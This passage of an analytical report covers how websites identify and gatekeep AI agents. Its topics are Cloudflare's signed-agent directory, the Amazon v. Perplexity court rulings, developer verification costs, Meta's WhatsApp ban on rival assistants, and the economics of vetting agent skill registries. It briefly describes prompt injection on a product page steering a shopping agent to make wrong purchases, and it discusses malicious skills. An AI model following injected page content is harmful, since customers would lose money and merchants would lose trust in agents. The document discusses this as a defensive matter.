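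4. Cloudflare receives the request before the website does and checks the signature against the public key.
5. If the signature is valid and the service is in the directory, Cloudflare labels the request as coming from a signed agent.
6. The website's own security rules determine whether the agent gets in.

A signed request to the Riverside Theatre, the invented ticket seller, might look like this:

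```
GET /seats HTTP/1.1
Host: riverside-theatre.example
Signature-Agent: helper-agent.example
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796472000; expires=1796472060;
  keyid="k7Qx"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=p4Lm...
```

The Signature-Agent line shows where to find the public key. The next line lists what the signature covers, when the service made it, when it expires and which key to use. The signature here covers only the theatre's domain and the name of the signing service, and it expires after 60 seconds.

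Someone who copied this signature could not use it on another website, because the domain would not match. But the signature does not cover "/seats", so the thief could attach it to a different request to the theatre until it expired. The thief would first need access to one end of the connection, because web traffic is normally encrypted. A short lifetime also limits reuse, though the signature in Cloudflare's example lasts just over three hours. A site can prevent reuse by refusing any signature it has already received. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, asks for a standard way to do this that works outside Cloudflare's network.

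### Proving identity and getting approved

Anyone with a domain can publish a key and sign requests, and any website can check the signatures without Cloudflare's help. But Lee lists three conditions for getting into Cloudflare's directory: end users must direct the agent, the platform it runs on must sign its requests in a way that Cloudflare can validate, and the agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy.

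| | Proving identity | Getting approved |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Anyone with a domain and a pair of keys | Services that Cloudflare accepts |
| Who checks | Any website, or a company acting for it | Cloudflare |
| What it shows | Which service sent the request | That Cloudflare found the service met its policy |
| How a service can lose it | Someone steals its private key | Cloudflare removes it from the directory |

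The first four services that Cloudflare admitted were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Goose is an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Browserbase and Anchor Browser rent out remote browsers for other people's agents. Cloudflare also listed its own remote browser, Browser Rendering, so it was setting the admission rules for both its own product and two direct competitors.

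For a platform such as Browserbase, the signature identifies the company that runs the browser, not the customer who rents it. A signature cannot establish that an agent's intentions are good, although Browserbase compares it to a passport and writes that it can use the signature to "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. The signature does give a website somebody to complain to, and Browserbase has a reason to drop customers who might get it removed from the directory.

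A service can also use separate signatures for separate jobs. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering, the company's remote browser service, but has its own signature. A website can therefore admit the scanner and block everyone else who uses Browser Rendering.

### The dispute over Cloudflare's directory

"The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers", a pseudonymous essay, calls Cloudflare's signed agents programme "a wolf in sheep's clothing". According to positiveblue's summary in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, the essay's main objection is that people who build for the web should not have to apply to one company for permission. Anyone can take part in an open protocol by following its rules, whereas Cloudflare's programme requires a vendor's approval.

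That criticism applies to the directory but not to the signatures. Nemethi, writing for a group called the Agent Community, considers Web Bot Auth a good standard but objects to what Cloudflare has built around it. By Nemethi's account, applicants must reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare delists any service that becomes inactive until its traffic returns. A small service could get stuck because websites that block unapproved agents prevent it from building up the traffic it needs for approval.

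Nemethi accepts that manual vetting and traffic minimums help keep the label reliable for Cloudflare's paying customers, but argues that they also give Cloudflare an advantage that competitors would find hard to copy. Nemethi also objects that the programme treats agents as well-behaved crawlers. A crawler only fetches pages, but an agent may accept terms or place an order, and a signature doesn't show the agent's purpose or what its user has agreed to. Nemethi wants a neutral directory and portable records of an agent's purpose, the terms it accepted and what it did.

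Some critics have a commercial interest. Bright Data sells tools for collecting data from websites, which is harder for its customers when sites can easily refuse unapproved bots. The Agent Community now promotes a verification scheme that it runs. Cloudflare's interest is at least as large, since it sells the security service that uses the directory, rents out remote browsers and wants to help websites charge for access. In *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, the journalist Mathew Ingram sees virtually no chance that AI companies as a whole will agree to such payments.

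Cloudflare says website owners decide which agents may use their sites and need better information to do so. Owners also pay for the computers and bandwidth that visitors use. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that by September 2026, more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network was automated. That figure includes search engines and other crawlers, so agents account for only part of it. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, reports billions of requests from well-behaved bots for pages that had not changed since the last visit. A list of well-behaved bots wouldn't reduce the cost of these requests, but identifying the bots would let a site limit how often each one returns.

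Cloudflare has also proposed a way for websites to rely on other people's lists. Each list, called a registry, is a plain text file of web addresses where agents publish their keys. Cloudflare compares registries to the lists of IP addresses that anyone can write and share, and hopes for an "open ecosystem of curators". PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* explains that a website can import several registries at once. For example, a theatre association could publish a registry for ticket sellers that includes small agents Cloudflare has never approved.

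This is a good answer to the charge that the design requires a single gatekeeper. It does less to limit Cloudflare's influence in practice, because most website owners probably won't look for another list if their security service already includes one. The directory's influence also depends on how a site treats unlisted agents. Being left off the list is an inconvenience if the site only adds a few extra checks, but if the site blocks unlisted agents, Cloudflare decides whether they get in at all.

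Cloudflare's earlier directory listed only bots it considered good, but its newer one, BotBase, is meant to cover every known bot and agent, including bad ones. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* warns that services that abuse their position will lose their verified status. BotBase thus combines an allowlist with continued monitoring of the services on it.

### The person behind the agent

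A legitimate, correctly signed agent can still have a dishonest user. If one person uses ChatGPT agent to test stolen passwords, a website that can identify only the service must either tolerate the abuse or block all of the service's customers. Cloudflare published two posts about this problem in November 2026. *See the agents, set the terms* introduced new controls for site owners on 4 November, and *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* set out a broader position the next day.

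The posts concern personal agents that run on a company's computers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. The second lists 14 problems that such agents create, nearly all of which cost websites money or cause them trouble (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). A shop may have to handle a dispute over an agent's order, and a publisher earns nothing from an ad that no person saw. Websites also plan their capacity for people, who get tired, while agents work around the clock and do many things at once.

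A website could once block such go-betweens and ask people to visit directly. Cloudflare thinks this will stop working if most traffic comes from agents, though its post gives neither their current share nor a date when they might become the majority. It instead proposes an "Intermediation Principle", under which users and websites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent stands between them. The website should be able to recognise returning customers and hold both abusive customers and the agent's operator to account.

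Rijo describes three controls that Cloudflare's customers could use that week:

- They can see which personal agents visit their site.
- They can block some agents only on pages that carry advertisements.
- They can act against one abusive account through a "Hashed User ID" without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

The last control makes an allowlist less crude, because a provider no longer has to lose access over one bad customer. It also requires websites to tell an agent's users apart, which brings back the privacy risks of tying agents to people. Cloudflare's post describes four levels of user identity, so a site doesn't have to ask for the same amount of information in every case.

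Cloudflare also announced a coalition for "Trusted Agent Delegation", which plans to take this work to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. Cloudflare did not name the members. Web Bot Auth gives services a common way to sign requests, but Cloudflare is still seeking an open standard for showing whom an agent works for. An IETF standard would let other companies build compatible systems, but it would not settle who decides which agents are acceptable.

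### Amazon goes to court

Signatures help with agents that are willing to identify themselves. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser, Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products did not have permission to use the store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, after technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed.

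Perplexity defended its refusal in a statement reposted by Sneos (2025), arguing that an assistant uses its owner's credentials and permissions, and so must be "indistinguishable from you". It added that companies have no right to discriminate against people based on which AI they choose. Perplexity's position is almost the opposite of Cloudflare's, because a website can't make rules for an agent it doesn't recognise.

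Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Perplexity's Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She considered the question close. The order followed the precedent of *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a case about a service that sent messages through Facebook. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the principle that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when the user consents. Within weeks, two judges of the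 Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the injunction until the court could hear Perplexity's appeal.

### Who "accesses" a website

Much of the argument at the June hearing was about analogies. Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reported that Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as working like an efficient human shopper.

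On 4 August 2026, the court overturned the injunction. The opinion, by Judge Milan Smith, does not choose between these analogies and instead follows the data. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lays out the path:

1. The user's browser asks Amazon's server for a page and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
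3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as where to click.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again if necessary.

The court understood "access" to mean entering a computer, and concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with them. It also rejected the idea that the Assistant had entered them on Perplexity's behalf. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read that word as referring to people and organisations. It regarded the Assistant, however advanced, as a tool, and the user as the one who accesses Amazon with it.

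The judges found that two earlier cases were of limited use. In *Power Ventures*, the court focused on whether the company had authorisation and assumed that it accessed Facebook's servers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, BrandTotal was not liable for using a browser extension to collect data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, because it also clicks and types. But the decisive fact for the Ninth Circuit was that Perplexity's servers still had no direct contact with the website.

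The court was also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law, and under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had violated the CFAA by accessing Amazon, customers who used the Assistant might have committed a crime by helping. The claim under Californian law failed as well. That law defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who causes the access, and the court had decided that this was the user.

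EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the ruling because large companies often use the CFAA to threaten small ones that make useful tools. The court drew on that brief to describe the technology. The description is accurate, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on an engineering choice. The court might have ruled differently if the browser had run in Perplexity's data centre instead of on the customer's computer, even though Perplexity's servers choose each click in either case.

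### Amazon's security argument

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. In its petition, Amazon called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026).

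The concern is reasonable because the Assistant works inside a customer's account, where it can reach the checkout. A prompt injection on a product page could make it order the wrong goods or send them to the wrong address. Amazon would have to deal with the complaint, and it couldn't easily tell whether the customer or the software had made the purchase.

But a security risk from agents in general doesn't show that Amazon needs to exclude one company's agent altogether. Amazon could, for example, ask for human approval before payment, and a permission file is one way to publish such a rule. Amazon would still need to know when an agent was shopping, which Perplexity had refused to tell it. Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals, but that claim is more about competition law than computer security.

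In August, the judges found that the remaining factors for an injunction all favoured Perplexity, but they didn't decide whether Comet was safe. Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September, the court turned down Amazon's request (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August decision stayed in place, and the case went back to the lower court.

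### What website owners can still do

**Technical blocking.** The court lifted an order against Perplexity but did not order Amazon to admit the Assistant, so Amazon can still try to detect and block it. Ropes & Gray recommend bot detection, limits on request rates, and rules that require agents to identify themselves. Detection is difficult because requests from Comet come from the customer's own browser and account. Amazon would have to look for unusual behaviour, such as clicks that come too quickly or too regularly, and would sometimes block real people by mistake. A company that deliberately gets around such blocks may face claims under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor mentions US copyright law's ban on circumventing digital locks, which the court did not consider.

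**Contracts.** In a footnote, the court confirmed Amazon can still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in the Ninth Circuit, but a lower court later found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

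Amazon is in a harder position because the people who have clearly agreed to its terms are its customers. It could close their accounts or sue them, but few shops want to treat paying customers that way. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) includes a comment by the law professor Eric Goldman, who worries that if every website wrote its own restrictions and courts enforced them all, ordinary people could break the law by failing to read the terms of each site they visited. He also acknowledges that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that websites need some legal power to keep out attackers, though they tend to claim more than they need.

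**Other claims against the provider.** The court expressly left open claims for torts, which are civil wrongs such as interfering with somebody's property. Goldman points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG continued to help them, including by helping them avoid Ticketmaster's blocks. Amazon might argue that Perplexity's constant instructions to the Assistant are similar help. Courts would then have to decide how much a provider can do before they hold it responsible as well as the user.

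The largest gap concerns cloud agents, such as Muse and Dots, which run on their provider's computers. Those computers contact websites directly, and the Ninth Circuit relied on the absence of such contact. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises providers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. A court might still find that the user accesses the site, or that the user's permission is enough, but the August opinion does not resolve either question.

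Cloudflare designed its signatures for these same agents. When a provider runs its agents in the cloud and signs their requests, a website has clear evidence of who contacted it. A provider whose agent runs unmarked in the customer's browser is harder to block and, for now, better protected against a hacking claim in the Ninth Circuit. Websites that want agents to identify themselves may therefore have to offer something in return, such as fewer checks or faster access, as Chan and colleagues suggested for separate agent channels.

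## What entry requirements cost developers and competition

Entry requirements burden developers even when nobody charges a fee. A developer may have to sign an agent's requests, apply to a directory and wait for an answer. This takes money, identity papers and time, and the developer may still be refused. Users also lose useful components when developers give up before publishing them. That loss is easy to overlook because nobody complains about a component that never appeared, whereas developers complain loudly about the burden on themselves. Competition suffers if the gatekeeper, a body whose approval others need to reach users or websites, also sells products that compete with those it admits.

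### Why a fixed cost removes small developers first

Suppose, as an invented example, that passing a registry's vetting costs every applicant $300 in fees and working time. Developers earn $2 from each user, and each user gets another $10 of benefit.

| Skill | Expected users | Developer's income | Income after vetting | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choir planner | 50 | $100 | −$200 | $500 |
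| Beekeeping log | 200 | $400 | $100 | $2,000 |
| Tax helper | 5,000 | $10,000 | $9,700 | $50,000 |
| Email assistant | 200,000 | $400,000 | $399,700 | $2,000,000 |

The choir planner's developer would lose $200 by applying, so they don't apply. This is sensible for the developer but bad overall, because the developer and the choirs would together have gained $600 from a skill that would have cost $300 to vet.

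Uncertainty drives out more people. A developer who may be refused will apply only if

chance of approval × income > cost of applying

If half of all applicants fail, the beekeeper expects 0.5 × $400 = $200, which no longer covers the $300. The same risk barely affects the email assistant's developer. Delay also hurts a large company less, because it has other products to sell while it waits.

These losses matter more because some small products become large. Suppose 10,000 hobbyists expect an average of $100 each from their skills, and one skill in 1,000 would have become a great success. The $300 cost stops all 10,000 hobbyists, including the ten who would have succeeded.

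A fixed cost also deters developers who expect to earn little, whether or not they are honest. A thief who hopes to make $5,000 from stolen passwords will still pay $300. How much a fee deters attackers depends on whether the registry charges per account or per skill. The ClawHub account "hightower6eu" published 314 malicious skills. A $25 fee per account would have cost its owner $25, while a $25 fee per skill would have cost $7,850. But a fee per skill would fall heavily on honest people who give away dozens of skills.

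### What happened to phone apps when costs rose

The best evidence on how many products disappear comes from phone apps, so it is only an analogy for agents. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Under the law, developers must ask permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising. They must also let customers see, correct and erase their data, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

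A study tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play app store from July 2016 to October 2019. It attributes the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to GDPR. The number of new apps also fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

The number of lost apps is a poor measure of the loss to users, because many apps have hardly any users. Janßen and colleagues therefore built a model of which apps people use and when developers find it worthwhile to launch one, then compared the long-run results with and without GDPR. In the model, GDPR reduced both total app use and consumer surplus (the difference between what apps are worth to users and what users pay for them) by about a third.

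Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control condition and left out a key variable. They think it probably overestimates how many apps GDPR removed, since other changes in the Play Store may explain some of the exits. If a store clears out abandoned apps in the same months that a law takes effect, a before-and-after comparison will attribute all the exits to the law. The objection is mainly about exits, but the lack of a control condition also makes it hard to know how many new apps would have appeared without GDPR.

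There are further reasons not to apply these figures to an agent registry. GDPR raised developers' costs, but it also reduced their income by making it harder to earn money from data. It was also a law, and no gatekeeper chose whom to admit. The estimated loss excludes the value of better privacy, although NBER's summary says the law made apps less intrusive. The study makes it plausible that higher costs prevent many useful products from appearing, but it is not a reason to expect that a directory would lose half its newcomers by adding a two-hour form.

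### Google's identity check for Android developers

Android phones have long let people install apps from outside Google Play, which is called sideloading. Google now wants every app, including those from other companies' stores, to come from a verified person or company. The rule covers certified devices, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source apps, says more than 95% of Android devices outside China are certified, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

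Developers must provide a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and possibly a government identity document, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*. FoxData's *Google Confirms Android Developer Verification Mandate* also lists a one-time fee of $25. These requirements tie apps to a developer's identity but don't include a review of what the apps do.

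Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* justifies the rule by pointing to app scams that often come from repeat offenders. Identity checks are best suited to this problem. When Google announced the rule in August 2025, it also said it had found over 50 times more malware from sideloading over the internet than on Google Play.

The comparison shows that sideloading is riskier, but not how much of the difference identity checks would remove. Google Play also scans and reviews apps, and people who sideload may be looking for different software, such as pirated games. A ratio also doesn't give the risk of a single installation, which may be small even if it is fifty times as high.

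F-Droid said in September 2025 that Google's registration rule would end its project in its existing form. It said it could not force the developers of its apps to register with Google. It also could not register the apps in its own name, because that would in effect take over the exclusive right to distribute other people's work. A volunteer who wrote a free app years ago has little reason to send Google a copy of their passport, and some developers have good reasons to stay anonymous. The rule also creates a competition problem, because Google runs the largest Android store and would decide whether developers can reach users through rival stores.

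Google has made some concessions. AllMind AI's *New ‘Android Developer Verifier’ app coming to phones* reports plans for limited accounts that let students and hobbyists share apps with up to 20 devices, and for an "advanced" route that lets users still install unregistered apps. The limited accounts address the problem in the invented example quite well, because a developer can find out whether anyone wants an app before deciding whether full registration is worth the trouble. The advanced route puts the burden on users, who face extra steps and warnings, and many will probably give up.

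The Android Developers Blog (2026) reported in June that developers had registered millions of apps since March. Those apps account for almost every Google Play install and for most installs that come from other sources. That is good coverage for users, but the share of installs covered can stay high even if many small developers leave. If the choir planner in the invented example disappeared, the remaining three skills would still account for 99.98% of users.

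Google plans to start enforcing developer verification in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 and to extend the rule worldwide in 2027. Its earlier timeline covered any app on a certified device in the four countries, but the June plan begins with installations from seven stores. Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* lists them as Google Play and the stores of six phone makers. The first phase excludes F-Droid and direct downloads from websites, so it will reveal little about how the rule affects F-Droid or the sideloaded malware that Google cited.

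### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rival assistants

Meta owns WhatsApp and also makes an AI assistant, Meta AI. Companies can connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API, for example to send order confirmations. AI companies used the API to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. These assistants included ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and smaller products such as Luzia, from the Spanish company Elcano, and Poke, from the Californian start-up Interaction.

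Meta had promoted conversations with AI chatbots on WhatsApp since 2022, according to the Italian Competition Authority's decision on the case (2025). It charged for them until November 2024, then made replies to users free. In March 2025, Meta began building its own assistant into the app. On 15 October, it changed its terms to ban other companies from using the API to offer AI assistants as their main service, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. It did not affect Meta AI, and businesses could still use AI for tasks such as taking restaurant orders.

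Meta gave the authority several reasons:

- It had built the API for businesses to talk to their customers, not for general-purpose assistants.
- Assistants strained the system and caused interruptions even at low levels of use.
- Their makers didn't need WhatsApp, because they could reach people through their own apps and websites.
- The change affected fewer than ten of about 600,000 business accounts in the EU.

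Security was not the main issue, so the case is evidence about gatekeepers' power, not about whether vetting keeps users safe.

OpenAI disputed the argument about strain. It said ChatGPT had only a few million weekly users on WhatsApp, compared with more than two billion for WhatsApp as a whole, and that OpenAI's own computers generated the replies. It offered to contribute staff and money. By OpenAI's account, Meta replied that the issue was strategic priorities, not commercial terms. Elcano asked Meta to exempt at least some kinds of message, also without success.

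The number of accounts is a poor measure of what users lost, because one of those accounts, ChatGPT, had between 500,000 and a million weekly users on WhatsApp in Italy alone. OpenAI said that most of its WhatsApp users had never tried ChatGPT before, and that few moved to its app when encouraged to. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users to a separate app in 2024, the number of monthly users fell by 50–60%. It expected at most half of its WhatsApp users to follow it elsewhere after the ban. Both companies wanted the authority to intervene, and Meta countered that people already used Luzia mostly through Luzia's own app.

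Some of Meta's own statements weaken its defence. It told the authority that people could switch between assistants at little or no cost and often used several. But in an April 2025 call with investors, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, doubted that people would use multiple agents for exactly the same things. He also expected an assistant's memory of past conversations to matter more in setting it apart from others. If he is right, a few months as the only assistant on WhatsApp could give Meta AI an advantage that lasts after rivals return.

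### The Italian and European orders

On 22 December 2025, the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend new WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots in Italy while it investigated. The authority estimated that WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, which Meta also owns, had 60–70% of the monthly users of messaging apps in the EU. In its press release, *A576* (2025), the authority warned of "serious and irreparable harm to competition". Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

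The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its own case in December. On 4 March 2026, Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee, which the Commission concluded was equivalent to a ban in practice. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) called the fee economically unsustainable for competitors but did not give the amount.

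A charge for each message can exclude companies that a fixed fee would not. Suppose a free assistant earns 50 cents a month from each user and sends each user 100 messages a month. At one cent per message, it loses 50 cents a month on every user. Adding users increases the loss, so even a very large company would have to leave or start charging users.

On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access within five working days on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or until June 2029, whichever comes first. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the order at 10% of Meta's annual turnover. In its full decision, published since, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals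 didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, Associated Press, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It complained that OpenAI and other large companies could now use a paid product for free while many European businesses paid for it. That objection is fair if access is free, but it wouldn't apply if the companies paid enough to cover Meta's costs.

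So far, the Commission has found only that Meta appears "at first sight" to have broken the law, which is enough for a temporary order but not for a final decision.

The legal argument against Meta depends partly on WhatsApp's earlier openness. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a commentary critical of Meta, cites the EU Court of Justice's 2025 *Android Auto* judgment. On this reading, a dominant company that built a platform for others to use can't freely refuse them access. The owner of an agent directory could face a similar claim if it invites outside developers and later reserves the best categories for itself, but only if it is dominant. Smaller gatekeepers can usually admit whom they like.

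### What a market without checks costs

Supporters of entry requirements can reply that insecurity also drives people away. In the invented example, an honest skill gives its user $10 of benefit. Suppose a malicious one gives no benefit and does $2,000 of damage. If a user can't tell them apart, and *p* is the share of malicious skills, installing an unknown skill is worthwhile only if

$10 × (1 − *p*) > $2,000 × *p*

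which means *p* must be below about 0.5%. At the 0.16% prevalence in the survey by Liu and colleagues, the user can expect to gain $6.78 from each installation. At the 12% that Koi found on ClawHub in February 2026, the expected result is a loss of $231, so a careful user would install nothing from a stranger.

Honest newcomers would suffer most from an unsafe registry. People might still trust a skill from Google or Microsoft, but they would have no reason to risk installing the beekeeping log. Its developer would earn nothing there, compared with $100 in a vetted registry after paying $300 to enter. An open registry full of malware can therefore protect established companies just as effectively as an expensive allowlist.

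By the same numbers, vetting costs too much for components with few users. At 0.16% prevalence, a perfect check would prevent about $3.22 of expected losses per installation, so the $300 check costs more than it saves below roughly 93 users. It would save about $640 across the beekeeping log's 200 users but only about $160 across the choir planner's 50. Full vetting makes sense for popular components, while small ones need something cheaper, such as an automatic scan and strict limits on what they can access.

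### Conditions that reduce the cost

Published criteria let developers judge their chances of approval before doing the work. Google's requirement is easy to understand, and most developers who are willing to give their names can meet it. Meta also published its terms, but this helped developers little because Meta alone decided which services the terms covered. As an assistant, ChatGPT would have been ineligible however it behaved. To be useful, criteria therefore have to cover conduct that applicants can change, and they have to bind the gatekeeper too. OpenAI and Anthropic meet only part of this test with their agent directories, because they publish detailed rules but can remove a listing for any reason.

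Two kinds of deadline would help developers. The first limits how long a gatekeeper may take to decide, which would have helped the developer who waited almost two months for OpenAI to approve a small fix. Admitting applicants automatically when the deadline passes would be dangerous, because attackers could flood the queue and wait. It is safer to admit them with limits, such as the 20-device cap on Google's hobbyist accounts. The second kind gives developers notice before the rules change. Google announced its requirement about 13 months before enforcement was due to start, while Meta gave existing assistants three months and newcomers none. Elcano's experience in 2024 suggests that even a planned move can lose half a product's users.

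An appeal has to go to someone who can overrule the gatekeeper. OpenAI and Elcano objected to Meta without success. The competition authorities overruled Meta, but the Italian order came almost ten weeks after the new terms, and the Commission's took nearly eight months. The Italian authority could act fairly quickly because it had been investigating Meta AI since July. A start-up that depends on one platform may run out of money before an authority reaches even a temporary decision. Faster appeals would need an independent reviewer whose decisions the gatekeeper had agreed in advance to follow.

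A neutral operator would do most to reduce the harm to competition. It could have measured whether AI assistants really strained WhatsApp's systems, then limited their traffic or set a price that covered the cost. Meta had charged for these conversations before, and Elcano's payments for Luzia rose from about $5,000 a month to more than $1 million in just over a year. A neutral body could also hold Android developers' identity records, so that rival stores would not depend on Google. Cloudflare's directory raises the same concern because it lists the company's own remote browser beside those of two competitors.

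Even a neutral operator has a reason to approve too many applicants if it depends on their fees. TRUSTe did not compete with the websites it certified, but it earned its money from them and rarely turned them away. Funding from agent makers would weaken that incentive but might bring back the pressure to keep out their rivals. If the operator published its rejection rates for each funder's products and for those of the funder's competitors, outsiders could at least look for signs of such pressure.

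## When a list does better than a detector, and how the two are combined

An allowlist lets in few malicious components but shuts out many harmless ones, while an open registry with a detector lets in most harmless components and some malicious ones. Which does better depends on the ratio of the harm a malicious component does to the good a harmless one does, and one can calculate the ratio at which the answer changes.

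### The break-even rule

The calculation uses these quantities:

- *p* is the prevalence of malicious components among those submitted.
- *V* is the value of admitting one harmless component, and *L* is the loss from admitting one malicious component.
- *r* is the detector's recall and *f* is its false-positive rate. The registry blocks everything the detector flags.
- *a* is the share of harmless components that the list admits, and *m* is the share of malicious ones that it admits by mistake.

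The average result for each submitted component is then:

detector = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

list = (1 − *p*)*aV* − *pmL*

The list wins if its result is higher, which means

*p*(1 − *r* − *m*)*L* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f* − *a*)*V*

and, if both of the longer brackets are positive,

*L*/*V* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f* − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r* − *m*)]

The numerator is the number of harmless components that users lose by switching from the detector to the list, and the denominator is the number of malicious ones they avoid. If the list admits as many harmless components as the detector and fewer malicious ones, it is better no matter how the two kinds of error are weighted. It is always worse if it admits fewer harmless components and no fewer malicious ones.

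The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a prevalence of 0.16%, and Guo and colleagues measured the detectors' rates. The other two inputs are assumptions: a list that admits 5% of harmless components and 0.1% of malicious ones. For Sentry's full mode, the break-even ratio is

(0.9984 × 0.716) ÷ (0.0016 × 0.015) ≈ 30,000

The list becomes the better choice only if a malicious component does at least 30,000 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. The table repeats the calculation for other detectors and for the 12% prevalence that Koi found on ClawHub in February.

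| Detector | Recall | Harmless components flagged | Break-even at 0.16% | Break-even at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 590 | 7 |
| VirusTotal, whole benchmark | 21.6% | 0.1% | 760 | 9 |
| VirusTotal, real attacks only | 87.9% | 0.1% | 4,900 | 58 |
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 30,000 | 350 |
| Sentry, if recall fell to 50% | 50% | 23.4% | 900 | 11 |

The break-even depends far more on recall than on false alarms. If Sentry never flagged a harmless component, its break-even would rise only from 30,000 to 40,000, but if attackers learned to evade it half the time, the figure would fall to 900. Prevalence matters just as much as recall. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's estimate that a single campaign made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, well above Koi's count of 8% in mid-February. At 20%, the break-even would be about 190 for Sentry and 5 for VirusTotal.

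To compete with a strong detector, a list also needs very good reviewers. If the list admitted 1% of malicious components instead of 0.1%, Sentry's break-even would rise to about 74,000, and at 1.6% the list could never beat Sentry. The same change would barely affect the comparison with VirusTotal, which misses so much that even a carelessly reviewed list keeps out more malware.

A registry that faces higher stakes can also make its detector stricter. The usual rule, which *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies to security alerts, is to act when the probability of an attack exceeds

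cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

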